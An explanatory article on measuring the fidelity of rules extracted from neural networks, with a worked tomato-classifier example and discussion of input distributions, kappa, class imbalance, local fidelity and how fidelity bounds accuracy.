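# Fidelity as a measure of rules extracted from neural networks, with and without test data

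## What is rule extraction, and why might there be no test data?

Rule extraction converts a trained neural network into something a person can read, usually a list of if-then rules or a decision tree, that gives the same or nearly the same outputs as the network. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, compare extraction to running a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like source code. The comparison is fair because a network's numbers determine its behaviour completely, just as machine code does, and are about as hard to read.

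Rule extraction is older than deep learning. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces it to a routine that Gallant published in 1988 to explain the conclusions of an expert system whose knowledge base was a neural network. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers. Many date from the 1990s, after which the number fell, then rose again as interest in explaining networks returned.

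### A small network and its rules

Most of this work concerns feedforward networks, in which numbers enter at an input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at an output layer, without ever flowing back. Each layer is made up of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation function of a rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs are close to the correct answers on a set of examples. In a classifier, the output stands for a class, such as "ripe" or "not ripe".

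Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Their network sorts tomatoes by colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). It has five inputs, one for each possible value, and each input is 1 if the tomato has that value and 0 if it does not. There are two hidden ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(4·red + 1·yellow + 1·small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

h₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

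The output unit computes σ(h₁ + h₂ − 1), where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The network's class is "ripe" when the result is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when h₁ + h₂ − 1 is zero or more. For a big red tomato, h₁ = 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and h₂ = 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the sum is 1 and the class is "ripe". Only six kinds of tomato exist in this little world, and the same arithmetic covers them all:

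| Tomato | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 | Output | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, big | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | ripe |
| red, medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | ripe |
| red, small | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | not ripe |
| yellow, any size | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | not ripe |

An if-then rule has a condition part and a conclusion: IF colour is red AND size is big THEN ripe. A rule list is a series of such rules in a fixed order, where the first rule whose conditions hold decides the class and a default at the end catches everything else. For the tomato network, this list will do:

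1. IF colour is red AND size is big THEN ripe.
2. ELSE IF colour is red AND size is medium THEN ripe.
3. ELSE not ripe.

A rule set has no fixed order, so it needs another way to settle conflicts between rules. A decision tree arranges the same kind of knowledge into a series of branching tests. In this example, the first test would be colour. Yellow leads straight to "not ripe", and red leads to a second test, on size, where small gives "not ripe" and anything larger gives "ripe". These end points are called leaves. *ReasonX* (2026) describes each path from the root to a leaf as a conjunction of conditions, so anyone can rewrite a tree as rules, one per leaf. All of these forms can be called "rule models".

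Rules can also take richer forms. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list M-of-N rules ("if at least two of these four conditions hold"), oblique rules, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and fuzzy rules, which use terms such as "high" and "low". They note that most extraction methods are designed for inputs in discrete categories, so a continuous quantity like weight in grams usually has to be divided into bands first.

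### Black-box, weight-based and mixed extraction

Extraction methods differ in how much of the network they use. Black-box extraction, called "pedagogical" in the older literature, uses only queries. A query gives the network one input and records its output. The method collects many of these input-output pairs and runs an ordinary rule-learning or tree-learning algorithm on them, treating the network's outputs as the correct answers. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced the classic example, TREPAN, which grows a decision tree from queries.

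A recent one comes from Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, who evolve rule sets. Their program keeps a population of candidates, recombines and mutates them, and favours those that match the network's output most often. It can also favour candidates with fewer conditions. (An older, weight-based method has the same name.)

Weight-based extraction, called "decompositional" in the older literature, works out when each unit is active and then combines these conditions into rules from inputs to output. In the tomato network, h₁ is 0 for every yellow tomato and for small red ones, and 1 for the rest. h₂ follows the same pattern. The output unit adds the two, which gives the rule list above.

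Early methods of this kind treated every hidden unit as either on or off. That suits sigmoid units, whose output tends towards one extreme or the other, but not ReLU units, whose output can be any positive number. Lal and Mithal handled the ReLU case by splitting the inputs into groups within which each unit's output is a weighted sum.

Mixed ("eclectic") extraction does some of both. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, whose 1995 survey established the three categories, used the term only for methods that use knowledge of the architecture or weights "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm" (as reproduced in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, 2018). One example, in Zhou's classification, is DEDEC, which ranks the input features by their influence on the output.

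Black-box extraction works on any model that accepts queries, but it captures only the behaviour that the queries reveal. According to Lal and Mithal, weight-based methods reach higher fidelity but produce rules that are harder to follow. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) points out that these methods also scale badly: several early algorithms searched through combinations of a unit's incoming weights, whose number grows exponentially with the number of connections.

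Rule extraction methods that read a network's weights often need data too. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) describes a weight-based system that passes the whole training set through the network and records how active each hidden unit is. The system fits rules that link the last hidden layer to the class, then takes each condition in those rules as a new target to explain from the layer before, and so on down to the inputs. In the paper's demonstration network, which computes "exactly one of two inputs is on", a single threshold on one hidden unit separates the two classes. The algorithm finds that threshold from the recorded activations, which it would not have without training examples.

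### Who wants the rules, and how to judge them

Most of this literature is written with clinicians in mind. Kodavanti and colleagues, who tested their method on data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, argue that doctors need rules that stay the same across the patient population. Popular tools such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, explain only single cases. Auditors and regulators have a related interest. Lal and Mithal cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which they read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

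Developers, by contrast, want rules to help them find mistakes. According to Andrews, Tickle and Diederich's chapter in *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks*, edited by Dybowski and Gant (2001), rules can show where in the input space the network produces false positives or false negatives, or where the training data were too sparse. They can also reveal an input that the network does not use, which a developer may then remove. The chapter adds that extraction, as developed at the time, did not verify a network against a specification. All of these uses assume that the rules behave as the network does, since an absurd rule reveals a fault in the network only if the network behaves the same way.

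Most researchers judge the quality of extracted rules by four criteria from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), which revised an earlier proposal by Towell and Shavlik.

Fidelity measures whether the rule model gives the same outputs as the network. Accuracy measures whether the rule model's outputs match the true labels, such as whether a tomato is actually ripe, regardless of the network's output. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can follow the rules, and researchers usually approximate it by counting the rules and their conditions. The tomato list scores well because it has only two rules, with two conditions each, and a default.

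Consistency is about whether the result is stable, but its definition varies. In the 2001 chapter, an algorithm is consistent if repeated runs on the same network produce the same rules. For Zhou, and for El Mekkaoui and colleagues, it is consistent if rules from different training sessions classify examples in the same way. Suppose a second run on the tomato network produced "IF yellow THEN not ripe, ELSE IF small THEN not ripe, ELSE ripe". The algorithm would be inconsistent by the 2001 definition because the rules had changed, even though every tomato would get the same class as before.

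The criteria also conflict. The 2001 chapter recommends prioritizing accuracy and fidelity in safety-critical uses such as patient monitoring, if necessary at the expense of comprehensibility.

### When the data are missing

In that chapter, the definitions of fidelity, accuracy and consistency all refer to a test set, which is a set of examples kept out of training. Only comprehensibility can be judged from the rules alone. Yet the person who has the network may have no test set. *Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) gives privacy and safety as the usual reasons. Its example is a credit-card dataset containing confidential personal records that a bank could not normally show to an outsider. A company that sells or licenses a model may also treat the data behind it as a trade secret. An organisation may also delete its records when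 a retention period ends but keep using the model it trained on them.

How serious the loss of test data is depends on whether the inputs are missing or only the true labels. Fidelity compares the network's outputs with the rule model's, and anyone who has both models can produce these outputs for any input. Measuring fidelity therefore requires inputs but no true labels. Kodavanti and colleagues score their rule sets this way even when they have the labels. The "accuracy" that their program maximises is agreement with the network, which is fidelity.

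In the mildest case, real inputs exist and only the labels are missing. A hospital has this week's measurements for its patients but will not know for years who develops heart disease. Someone with a crate of tomatoes can note the colour and size of each without cutting any open. Accuracy cannot be measured in either situation, but fidelity is no harder to measure than with a full test set.

Measuring fidelity is harder when only summary statistics remain, such as each feature's range or average, or how often each category occurs. There are then no inputs to feed to the two models, so someone has to generate synthetic inputs that fit the summary. Kodavanti and colleagues present one of their experiments as a case where only the network is left, but it belongs here because they draw each feature's values at random between the minimum and maximum in the original data, and generate as many inputs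 as the original dataset held.

Even a fuller summary that describes each feature separately does not determine how often combinations of features occur. If half of all tomatoes are red and a third are small, the share that are both could be anywhere from zero to a third. This matters because any fidelity figure is relative to an input distribution, that is, to how often each input occurs.

In the hardest case, only the network is available, and sometimes it can only be queried because its weights are hidden. Marton and colleagues designed a method for cases where the weights are available. They train a second network, the I-Net, on many networks fitted to artificial datasets, and it learns to convert a network's weights and biases directly into a decision tree. Once trained, the I-Net needs no data about the network it explains. However, it does not measure how often the tree agrees with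 that network, and someone must still supply inputs to measure this.

The weights also do not record which inputs are valid. The tomato network accepts any five numbers. Lal and Mithal's derivation relies on knowing, from the description of the features, that every tomato has exactly one colour and exactly one size. Without that description, someone might try a small tomato that is both red and yellow. Then h₁ = 4 + 1 + 1 − 5 = 1 and h₂ = 3 + 2 + 2 − 5 = 2, the sum is 2, and the network's class is "ripe". The rule list gives "not ripe". Whether that disagreement should lower the fidelity figure depends on the input domain, the set of all inputs the network could validly be given. Querying the network will not reveal the limits of that domain.

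## How is fidelity defined and computed?

Let N(x) stand for the class that the network gives to an input x, and R(x) for the class that the rule model gives to the same input. Fidelity over n inputs is then:

fidelity = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[R(xᵢ) = N(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the sum counts the matches. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) writes the measure this way. Some researchers instead use the share of inputs on which two models disagree, which is 1 minus fidelity. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists "churn" and "jitter" among the names for this disagreement rate.

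Any mismatch is a shortcoming of the rules and not of the network, as *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out for a decision tree that imitates a graph network, which classifies the nodes of a graph. (Elsewhere in work on graph networks, for instance in the software library PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, "fidelity" measures something else, namely the effect on the network's output of keeping or removing part of the input graph.)

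The n inputs should be ones that the extraction method has not used. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (*Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, 2022) warn that a tree can match the network closely on the tree's training inputs but less closely on new ones. *J-Miner* (2026), which recovers rules from language models fine-tuned to classify text, reports fidelity on held-out texts. Rules that used only layer 14 of the model reached a fidelity of 83.0 per cent on a sentiment task and 89.0 per cent on a toxicity task. For comparison, reading the class directly off the same layer matched the model's final class on 60.3 and 55.8 per cent of texts, respectively.

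### The input distribution

The formula above leaves open where the n inputs come from. A second definition makes this explicit. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, studied attacks that copy a network by querying it, and they defined the fidelity of the copy as a probability. Applied to rules, their definition is:

fidelity under P = Pr[R(x) = N(x)], where x is a random draw from P

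Fidelity is defined in terms of an input distribution, P, as well as the two models. Jagielski and colleagues let the choice of P depend on the purpose. An attacker who wants a copy that makes the same mistakes on ordinary data would use the distribution of that data as P. Someone looking for slightly altered inputs that fool the network would instead use a distribution of altered inputs. A copy has a fidelity of 1 under every possible P only if it gives the same output as the network on every input.

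The tomato network shows how much P can matter. The table compares the network with a rule model cruder than the list derived from the weights: IF colour is red THEN ripe, ELSE not ripe. It covers all six kinds of tomato and three possible crops. In the first crop, all six kinds are equally common. In the other two, small red tomatoes are rare in one and plentiful in the other, and the other five kinds are equally common.

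| Tomato | Network's output | Network's class | "Red means ripe" | Match | Equal crop | Few small reds | Many small reds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, big | 0.73 | ripe | ripe | yes | 16.7% | 19.8% | 12% |
| red, medium | 0.73 | ripe | ripe | yes | 16.7% | 19.8% | 12% |
| red, small | 0.27 | not ripe | ripe | no | 16.7% | 1% | 40% |
| yellow, big | 0.27 | not ripe | not ripe | yes | 16.7% | 19.8% | 12% |
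| yellow, medium | 0.27 | not ripe | not ripe | yes | 16.7% | 19.8% | 12% |
| yellow, small | 0.27 | not ripe | not ripe | yes | 16.7% | 19.8% | 12% |
| **Fidelity** | | | | | **83.3%** | **99%** | **60%** |

The rule disagrees with the network only on small red tomatoes, so its fidelity is 1 minus their share of the crop. The proportions of the other five kinds don't affect it. The same rule and network can therefore have a fidelity of 5/6, 99 per cent or 60 per cent, depending on the share of small red tomatoes.

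When the n inputs are random draws from P, the sample formula estimates the fidelity under P, with a precision that depends on n. Otherwise, it estimates the fidelity under some other distribution. For example, someone who has the tomato network but no crop can still list the six kinds of tomato and find that the rules match the network on five. The resulting fidelity of 83 per cent is for a crop with equal numbers of each kind, which may not resemble any farm's crop.

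### When one class dominates

Suppose a network outputs class A on 950 of 1,000 inputs and class B on the other 50. A rule model that always outputs A then has a fidelity of 95 per cent, even though it never matches the network on class B, which may well be the class that matters, such as "disease present".

The table compares it with a second rule model, which does distinguish the classes and matches the network on 910 of the A inputs and 40 of the B inputs.

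| | "Always A" | Second rule model |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 95% | 95% |
| Fidelity on the network's A inputs | 100% | 95.8% |
| Fidelity on the network's B inputs | 0% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

The middle rows show per-class fidelity, the share of matches within each class of inputs. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, that inputs can be grouped by either their true labels or the network's outputs. Without labelled data, only the network's outputs are available.

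Cohen's kappa compresses the comparison into one number by subtracting the agreement that one would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, or fidelity, and pₑ is the agreement that two models would reach if each kept its own class frequencies but assigned classes independently. The network outputs A 95 per cent of the time, so for "Always A" pₑ = 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The second rule model outputs A on 920 inputs and B on 80, which gives pₑ = 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.878 and κ = 0.072/0.122 = 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

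Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers (neither of them a rule model) that labelled the same 10,276 cases of written reasoning by language models. They agreed on 73.1 per cent of cases, but kappa was only 0.28. The two measures can also rank results differently. On one type of case, agreement was 82.3 per cent and kappa was 0.35, while on another, agreement was lower, at 80.8 per cent, but kappa was higher, at 0.42.

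Kappa can change with how common each class is, even when fidelity on each class stays the same. If a rule model matches the network on 90 per cent of A inputs and 90 per cent of B inputs, kappa is 0.80 when the classes are equally common but 0.43 when 95 per cent of inputs are A. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) shows that kappa is not robust to class imbalance and proposes a version that averages it with Youden's J. Here, J is the fidelity on A plus the fidelity on B minus 1, which is 0.80 for both mixtures.

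Another remedy is the F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares. The first is the share of inputs classified as B by the network that the rule model also classifies as B, and the second is the share of the rule model's B outputs that match the network. For the second rule model these are 40/50 and 40/80, which gives an F-score of 0.62. *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints* (2021), which extracts rules from models that predict personality from spending records, recommends this measure for imbalanced problems. Per-class fidelity seems the safest measure to report, since readers can see which classes the matches are in and do not have to trust a correction.

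### Gaps, conflicts and ties

Extracted rules do not always give exactly one class to every input, as the rule models discussed so far have. When they don't, the person computing fidelity has to make choices that affect the result.

A rule set for tomatoes might have three rules and no default: red and big means ripe, red and medium means ripe, and yellow means not ripe. No rule covers a small red tomato. If all six kinds are equally common and the uncovered tomato counts as a mismatch, fidelity is 83 per cent. Leaving it out raises fidelity to 100 per cent. With a default class, fidelity depends on the class chosen. "Not ripe" gives 100 per cent and "ripe" gives 83. *Extraction of Symbolic Rules from Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) adds a default rule for inputs that no other rule fits.

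Fidelity computed only on the inputs that the rules cover needs to be reported with a measure of coverage. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use "completeness" for the share of inputs covered, here five out of six. *Discovering Stock Price Prediction Rules of Bombay Stock Exchange* (2013) instead reports fidelity with the percentage of test examples on which no rule fires.

Rules can also conflict. The rules "red means ripe" and "small means not ripe" both apply to a small red tomato. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) formally defines a rule set as "contradictory" if no network could satisfy all its rules at once. This pair is contradictory because a network cannot give one tomato two classes. A rule set is "defective" if it allows more than one output for some input, as the set with the gap does.

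One way to get a single class from conflicting rules is to check them in a fixed order. With "yellow means not ripe" added to the pair, checking size first gives 100 per cent fidelity on the equal crop, and checking colour first gives 83 per cent. Another way is to weight the rules. *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* (2021), which deals with groups of decision trees rather than neural networks, adds up the weights of all matching rules for each class and picks the class with the largest total. Fidelity then measures the rules together with their weights, so a person who reads only the rules may not be able to predict the class.

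Ties are a smaller matter but can cause puzzling mismatches. In the tomato example, Lal and Mithal count an output of at least 0.5 as "ripe", but in their general method they look for outputs above 0.5. None of the six tomatoes gets an output of exactly 0.5, so the difference has no effect here. But if the constant in the output unit were −2 instead of −1, big and medium red tomatoes would both get exactly 0.5. Rules that followed one convention would then disagree with a network that followed the other on two of the six tomatoes.

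### Probabilities and continuous outputs

Comparing classes discards part of the network's output. The network gives a big red tomato 0.73, and a rule model that gave it 0.51 would count as a full match. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 count as a mismatch, although they are almost the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* therefore separates measures that compare classes from measures that compare probabilities.

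*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) requires both kinds of agreement. It looks for simple surrogates, such as a weighted vote among labelled examples, for large networks that make predictions from tables. A surrogate had to reach a kappa of at least 0.8 on held-out data and a correlation of at least 0.85 between its probabilities and the network's. Its accuracy also had to be within 3 percentage points of the network's, and it had to hold up in an experiment on the network's internal components, a requirement that goes beyond fidelity. For a network called TabPFNv2, a surrogate met all these requirements on 40 of 49 datasets. The surrogate for another network, Mitra, had a high enough correlation, 0.89, but failed with an accuracy gap of 4.5 points.

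When the network predicts a quantity, such as a price, exact matches are too rare to count. The usual replacement is R-squared, which *φ-Table* (2025) uses to measure surrogate fidelity:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (N(xᵢ) − R(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (N(xᵢ) − N̄)²

N(x) and R(x) are now numbers, and N̄ is the average of the network's outputs. The fraction compares the surrogate's squared errors with those from always guessing N̄. An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces every output, 0 means it does no better than always guessing N̄, and a negative value means it does worse.

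Other researchers use the average relative error or the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference. A lower number is better for some of these measures. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as an average loss and calls it somewhat paradoxical that lower fidelity is then better.

We can apply all these measures to "red means ripe" on the equal crop. For those that need numerical outputs, we assume the rule model gives 0.73 for red tomatoes and 0.27 for yellow ones.

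| Measure | Result | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of matching classes | 0.83 | 1 |
| Share of matches where the network's class is "ripe" | 1.00 | 1 |
| Share of matches where the network's class is "not ripe" | 0.75 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | 1 |
| F-score for "ripe" | 0.80 | 1 |
| R² | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 minus average relative error | 0.89 | 1 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.19 | 0 |

R² is low because the squared error on the single miss, the small red tomato, equals three quarters of the total squared variation in the network's outputs. R² can also change when the predicted classes do not. For example, if the rule model gave red tomatoes 0.58, the average of the network's three outputs for them, R² would double to 0.50 and the share of matching classes would still be 0.83.

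### Local and global fidelity

Each figure in that table is a global average over the whole input domain. Johansson and colleagues point out that such an average does not show whether the two models will agree on a particular input. Computing fidelity on selected parts of the domain shows in more detail where they agree.

Fidelity can be computed separately for different groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found significant gaps in surrogate fidelity between subgroups, generally largest in a dataset about law students with five racial groups. Adding extra examples of the rarer class left gaps of similar size. Fidelity can also be computed on only the inputs that the network gets wrong. Lal and Mithal trained a simple version of TREPAN on a dataset about cars, and its tree agreed with the network on 95.1 per cent of test inputs but on only 38.5 per cent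 of the network's errors. This check requires labelled data to identify the errors.

One can also compute fidelity separately for each rule or leaf. The rule "red means ripe" has two leaves when written as a tree. On the equal crop, the yellow leaf matches the network every time, and the red leaf matches it two times out of three. A user who knows this can rely on the tree for yellow tomatoes and be careful with red ones.

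Johansson and colleagues attach such estimates to every leaf of an extracted tree. The simplest estimate is the share of the leaf's training inputs to which the network gives the leaf's class. This tends to be too optimistic, particularly because a leaf in their trees could hold as few as five training inputs. They correct it using a separate calibration set labeled with the network's classes. For each new input, the method fits two curves from the tree's scores to the observed frequency of one class, one as if the network had given the new input that class and one as if it had not. The two results form the ends of an interval, and a wide interval means the estimate is uncertain.

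They demonstrated this on a network that predicts whether a molecule blocks a certain human enzyme, using data on 12,665 molecules. Some of the leaves for "does not block" had high estimated fidelity and narrow intervals, while others were much less reliable at predicting the network's output.

Local fidelity measures how well the rules match the network near one input. In the tomato example, the neighbourhood of a tomato consists of that tomato and all those that differ from it in one feature. Around a big red tomato, the rule "red means ripe" matches the network on three of four tomatoes, failing on the small red one. Around a big yellow tomato, it matches on all four. Under the earlier definition, local fidelity is fidelity with a distribution P that puts all its weight near one input.

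Most real inputs have too many neighbours to list, so researchers generate a sample of them. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) perturbs the chosen input repeatedly and computes R² between the two models' outputs on the perturbed inputs. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 synthetic inputs within a set radius and computes the root-mean-square error. The choice of radius affects the result, because a surrogate that fits well close to the input may fit badly further out.

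Comparisons between local and global surrogates sometimes mix these measures. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) scores its own local surrogate by matching classes on generated inputs, a global surrogate by matching classes on the training data, and LIME by a weighted R² on class probabilities. LIME's surrogate explained only 21.7 per cent of the variance in those probabilities. A surrogate with a low R² can still match the network's classes on most inputs. For example, "red means ripe" has an R² of 0.25 but matches the network on five tomatoes out of six.

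## How does fidelity differ from accuracy?

Fidelity ignores the true labels, so it can be high even when accuracy is low. This happens when the network is often wrong and the rules repeat its mistakes. The two measures still constrain each other. For two-class problems, the network's accuracy, the rules' accuracy and the rules' fidelity, all commonly published, can be used to calculate how many of the network's mistakes the rules share.

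### How far apart the accuracies can be

Suppose both models classify the same inputs, and someone knows the true labels. Wherever the models give the same class, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs add the same amount to each accuracy. Any gap in accuracy has to come from the inputs on which the models disagree, whose share is 1 minus fidelity. The gap is largest when one model is right on all of those inputs and the other on none:

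|accuracy of rules − accuracy of network| ≤ 1 − fidelity

The bound holds for any number of classes. If a network is 90 per cent accurate and the rules have a fidelity of 95 per cent, the rules' accuracy is between 85 and 95 per cent. Someone who has no labels can therefore bound the rules' accuracy if they know the network's accuracy from its documentation. However, all three figures must refer to the same input distribution. Fidelity measured on synthetic inputs does not limit the gap between the rules' accuracy and the network's on a hospital's real patients.

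In the tomato example, the rule "red means ripe" has a fidelity of 5/6 on a crop with equal numbers of all six kinds, because it disagrees with the network only about small red tomatoes. Suppose both models are right about the other five kinds. If small red tomatoes are unripe, the network is 100 per cent accurate and the rule 83 per cent. If they are ripe, the figures swap. Either way, the gap in accuracy is as wide as the bound allows. But if half of the small red tomatoes are ripe, both models are 92 per cent accurate, even though they still disagree about every small red tomato.

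Accuracy also sets a minimum for fidelity. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so fidelity is at least the sum of their accuracies minus 1. Two models that are each 95 per cent accurate must agree on at least 90 per cent of inputs, even if they are unrelated. Lal and Mithal report an example from Nursery, a dataset about nursery-school admissions. A decision tree trained only on the true labels matched the network on 98.4 per cent of test inputs, and a tree trained on the network's outputs matched it equally often. The accuracies of the first tree and the network, 97.5 and 98.8 per cent, guaranteed a fidelity of at least 96.3 per cent.

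### Four cells

With two classes, every input falls into one of four cells: both models are right, only the network is right, only the rules are right, or both are wrong. Call the shares a, b, c and d. When there are only two classes, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so the models agree in the "both right" and "both wrong" cells and nowhere else. This gives four equations:

network accuracy = a + b

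rule accuracy = a + c

fidelity = a + d

a + b + c + d = 1

Adding the first three and substituting the fourth gives a = (network accuracy + rule accuracy + fidelity − 1) / 2. The other cells follow by subtraction.

Craven and Shavlik published all three figures for TREPAN, the algorithm that grows a decision tree from queries, on four two-class problems. One was diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients, and another was predicting the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes. The other two used DNA. They were recognising promoters, the sites where the copying of a gene begins (468 examples), and recognising stretches that code for proteins (20,000 examples). Each network had a single layer of up to 40 hidden units, and each tree had at most 15 branching tests. The first three columns below are their results on held-out examples, in per cent, and the rest are calculated from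 the equations. Because of rounding, some sets of four cells add up to slightly more than 100.

| Problem | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Both right | Only network right | Only tree right | Both wrong | Network's errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 80.2 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 13.9 | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 82.0 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 40% |
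| Protein coding | 94.1 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 89.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 6.5 | 83% |

The heart disease tree repeats about 90 per cent of its network's errors, while the promoter tree repeats only about 40 per cent. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference in how well the trees imitate their networks, because each tree is about 3 points less accurate than its network. Across the ten rounds of testing, the promoter networks made about 44 errors. The trees repeated about 18 of them and gave the correct class on the other 26.

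Even 40 per cent is more than chance would produce, given that the promoter tree is wrong on only about 10 per cent of the examples the network gets right. But some of this overlap may have little to do with imitation, because some examples are hard for any model.

The cells also show how many of the tree's errors the network does not share. The promoter tree is wrong on 12.4 per cent of examples, and it is wrong while the network is right on 8.7 per cent of examples. So about seven in ten of this tree's errors are not shared by the network. For heart disease, the proportion is less than one in four.

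With three or more classes, the models can both be wrong and still disagree. The formula for a then gives only a minimum for the share of inputs on which both are right, and the estimated share of repeated errors becomes a maximum.

### Fidelity on the network's errors

The last column of the table gives fidelity on the inputs that the network gets wrong. Lal and Mithal measured this directly on four datasets. Besides Nursery and Cars, they used Adult Income, which involves predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and Contraception, which involves predicting whether a woman uses contraception.

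The table gives their results in per cent for two rule models. One is a simplified TREPAN, which learns only from the network's outputs on the training data. The other is a shortened version of the rule list that their method, NN2Rules, derives from the network's weights. The full list agrees with the network on every input, including those the network misclassifies. The shortened list keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training example.

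| Dataset | TREPAN, all test inputs | TREPAN, network's errors | Shortened list, all test inputs | Shortened list, network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 94.9 | 85.5 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| Contraception | 93.6 | 90.4 | 95.9 | 93.3 |
| Nursery | 98.4 | 87.5 | 98.5 | 53.1 |
| Cars | 95.1 | 38.5 | 94.5 | 53.8 |

Applying the four-cell equations to the accuracies that Lal and Mithal report reproduces the TREPAN column for errors to within a percentage point. This is a useful check on the method because many papers report the two accuracies and fidelity, but not fidelity on errors.

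Cars has by far the largest drop for TREPAN. The network is wrong on only 3.8 per cent of test inputs there, so its errors hardly affect overall fidelity. A tree that reproduced none of these errors but matched the network everywhere else would still have a fidelity of 96.2 per cent. Having so few errors also makes TREPAN's fidelity on them a rough estimate, since 38.5 per cent is consistent with matching 5 out of 13. The ordinary decision tree, which had never learned from the network, matched 46.2 per cent of the errors, or 6 out of 13, so little can be concluded from the difference between the two trees.

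These inputs matter most to a developer looking for faults. Suppose the network rejects a car that it should accept, and the developer reads the tree to find out why. If the tree accepts the car, none of its rules can explain the rejection, and the developer might even conclude that the network handles such cars correctly. On Cars, the tree and the network disagree in this way on about eight of the network's 13 errors.

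Lal and Mithal attribute the problem to the tree's training data. In their account, a network makes errors on test data because it learned false patterns in training, or because the training data were too sparse or noisy for it to learn real ones. A tree trained on the same data has few examples of how the network behaves on the inputs where these errors occur. Rules derived from the network's weights do not depend on such examples.

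The shortened list fits this explanation, because choosing rules by their use on the training data brings back the dependence on that data. On Nursery, the shortened list matches the network on 98.5 per cent of test inputs but on only 53.1 per cent of the network's errors, compared with 87.5 per cent for TREPAN. Lal and Mithal conclude that users can safely prune the full list to make it easier to follow. That seems right for someone who wants a summary of the network's usual behaviour, but not for someone looking for its mistakes.

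Even without labels, the network's documented accuracy sets a minimum for the tree's fidelity on the network's errors. In the heart disease example, the tree and the network disagree on 5.9 per cent of inputs, and the network is wrong on 15.5 per cent. Even if every disagreement fell on an error, the tree would repeat at least 62 per cent of the errors. On Cars, the models disagree on 4.9 per cent of inputs, which is more than the network's error rate of 3.8 per cent. From these figures alone, the tree could repeat none of the errors.

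### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

Zhou showed that a rule model cannot satisfy both criteria on an input that the network gets wrong. If one such input is added to the test set and the rules can be adjusted to give it either class, choosing the network's class lowers accuracy and choosing the true class lowers fidelity. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. It had come up in practice with an earlier algorithm for extracting rules from groups of networks, where one setting produced high fidelity and moderate accuracy and another produced the reverse.

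Fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the network is wrong. Where it is right, correcting the rules improves both. On promoters, the tree and the network disagree on 14.3 per cent of examples, and the network is right in most of these cases, which make up 8.7 per cent of all examples. Correcting the tree there would raise its fidelity to about 94 per cent and its accuracy to about 96 per cent. The two measures conflict on the 9.4 per cent of examples that the network gets wrong, where the tree currently gives the true class about 60 per cent of the time. Rules that scored perfectly on either measure would score 90.6 per cent on the other, which is the network's own accuracy.

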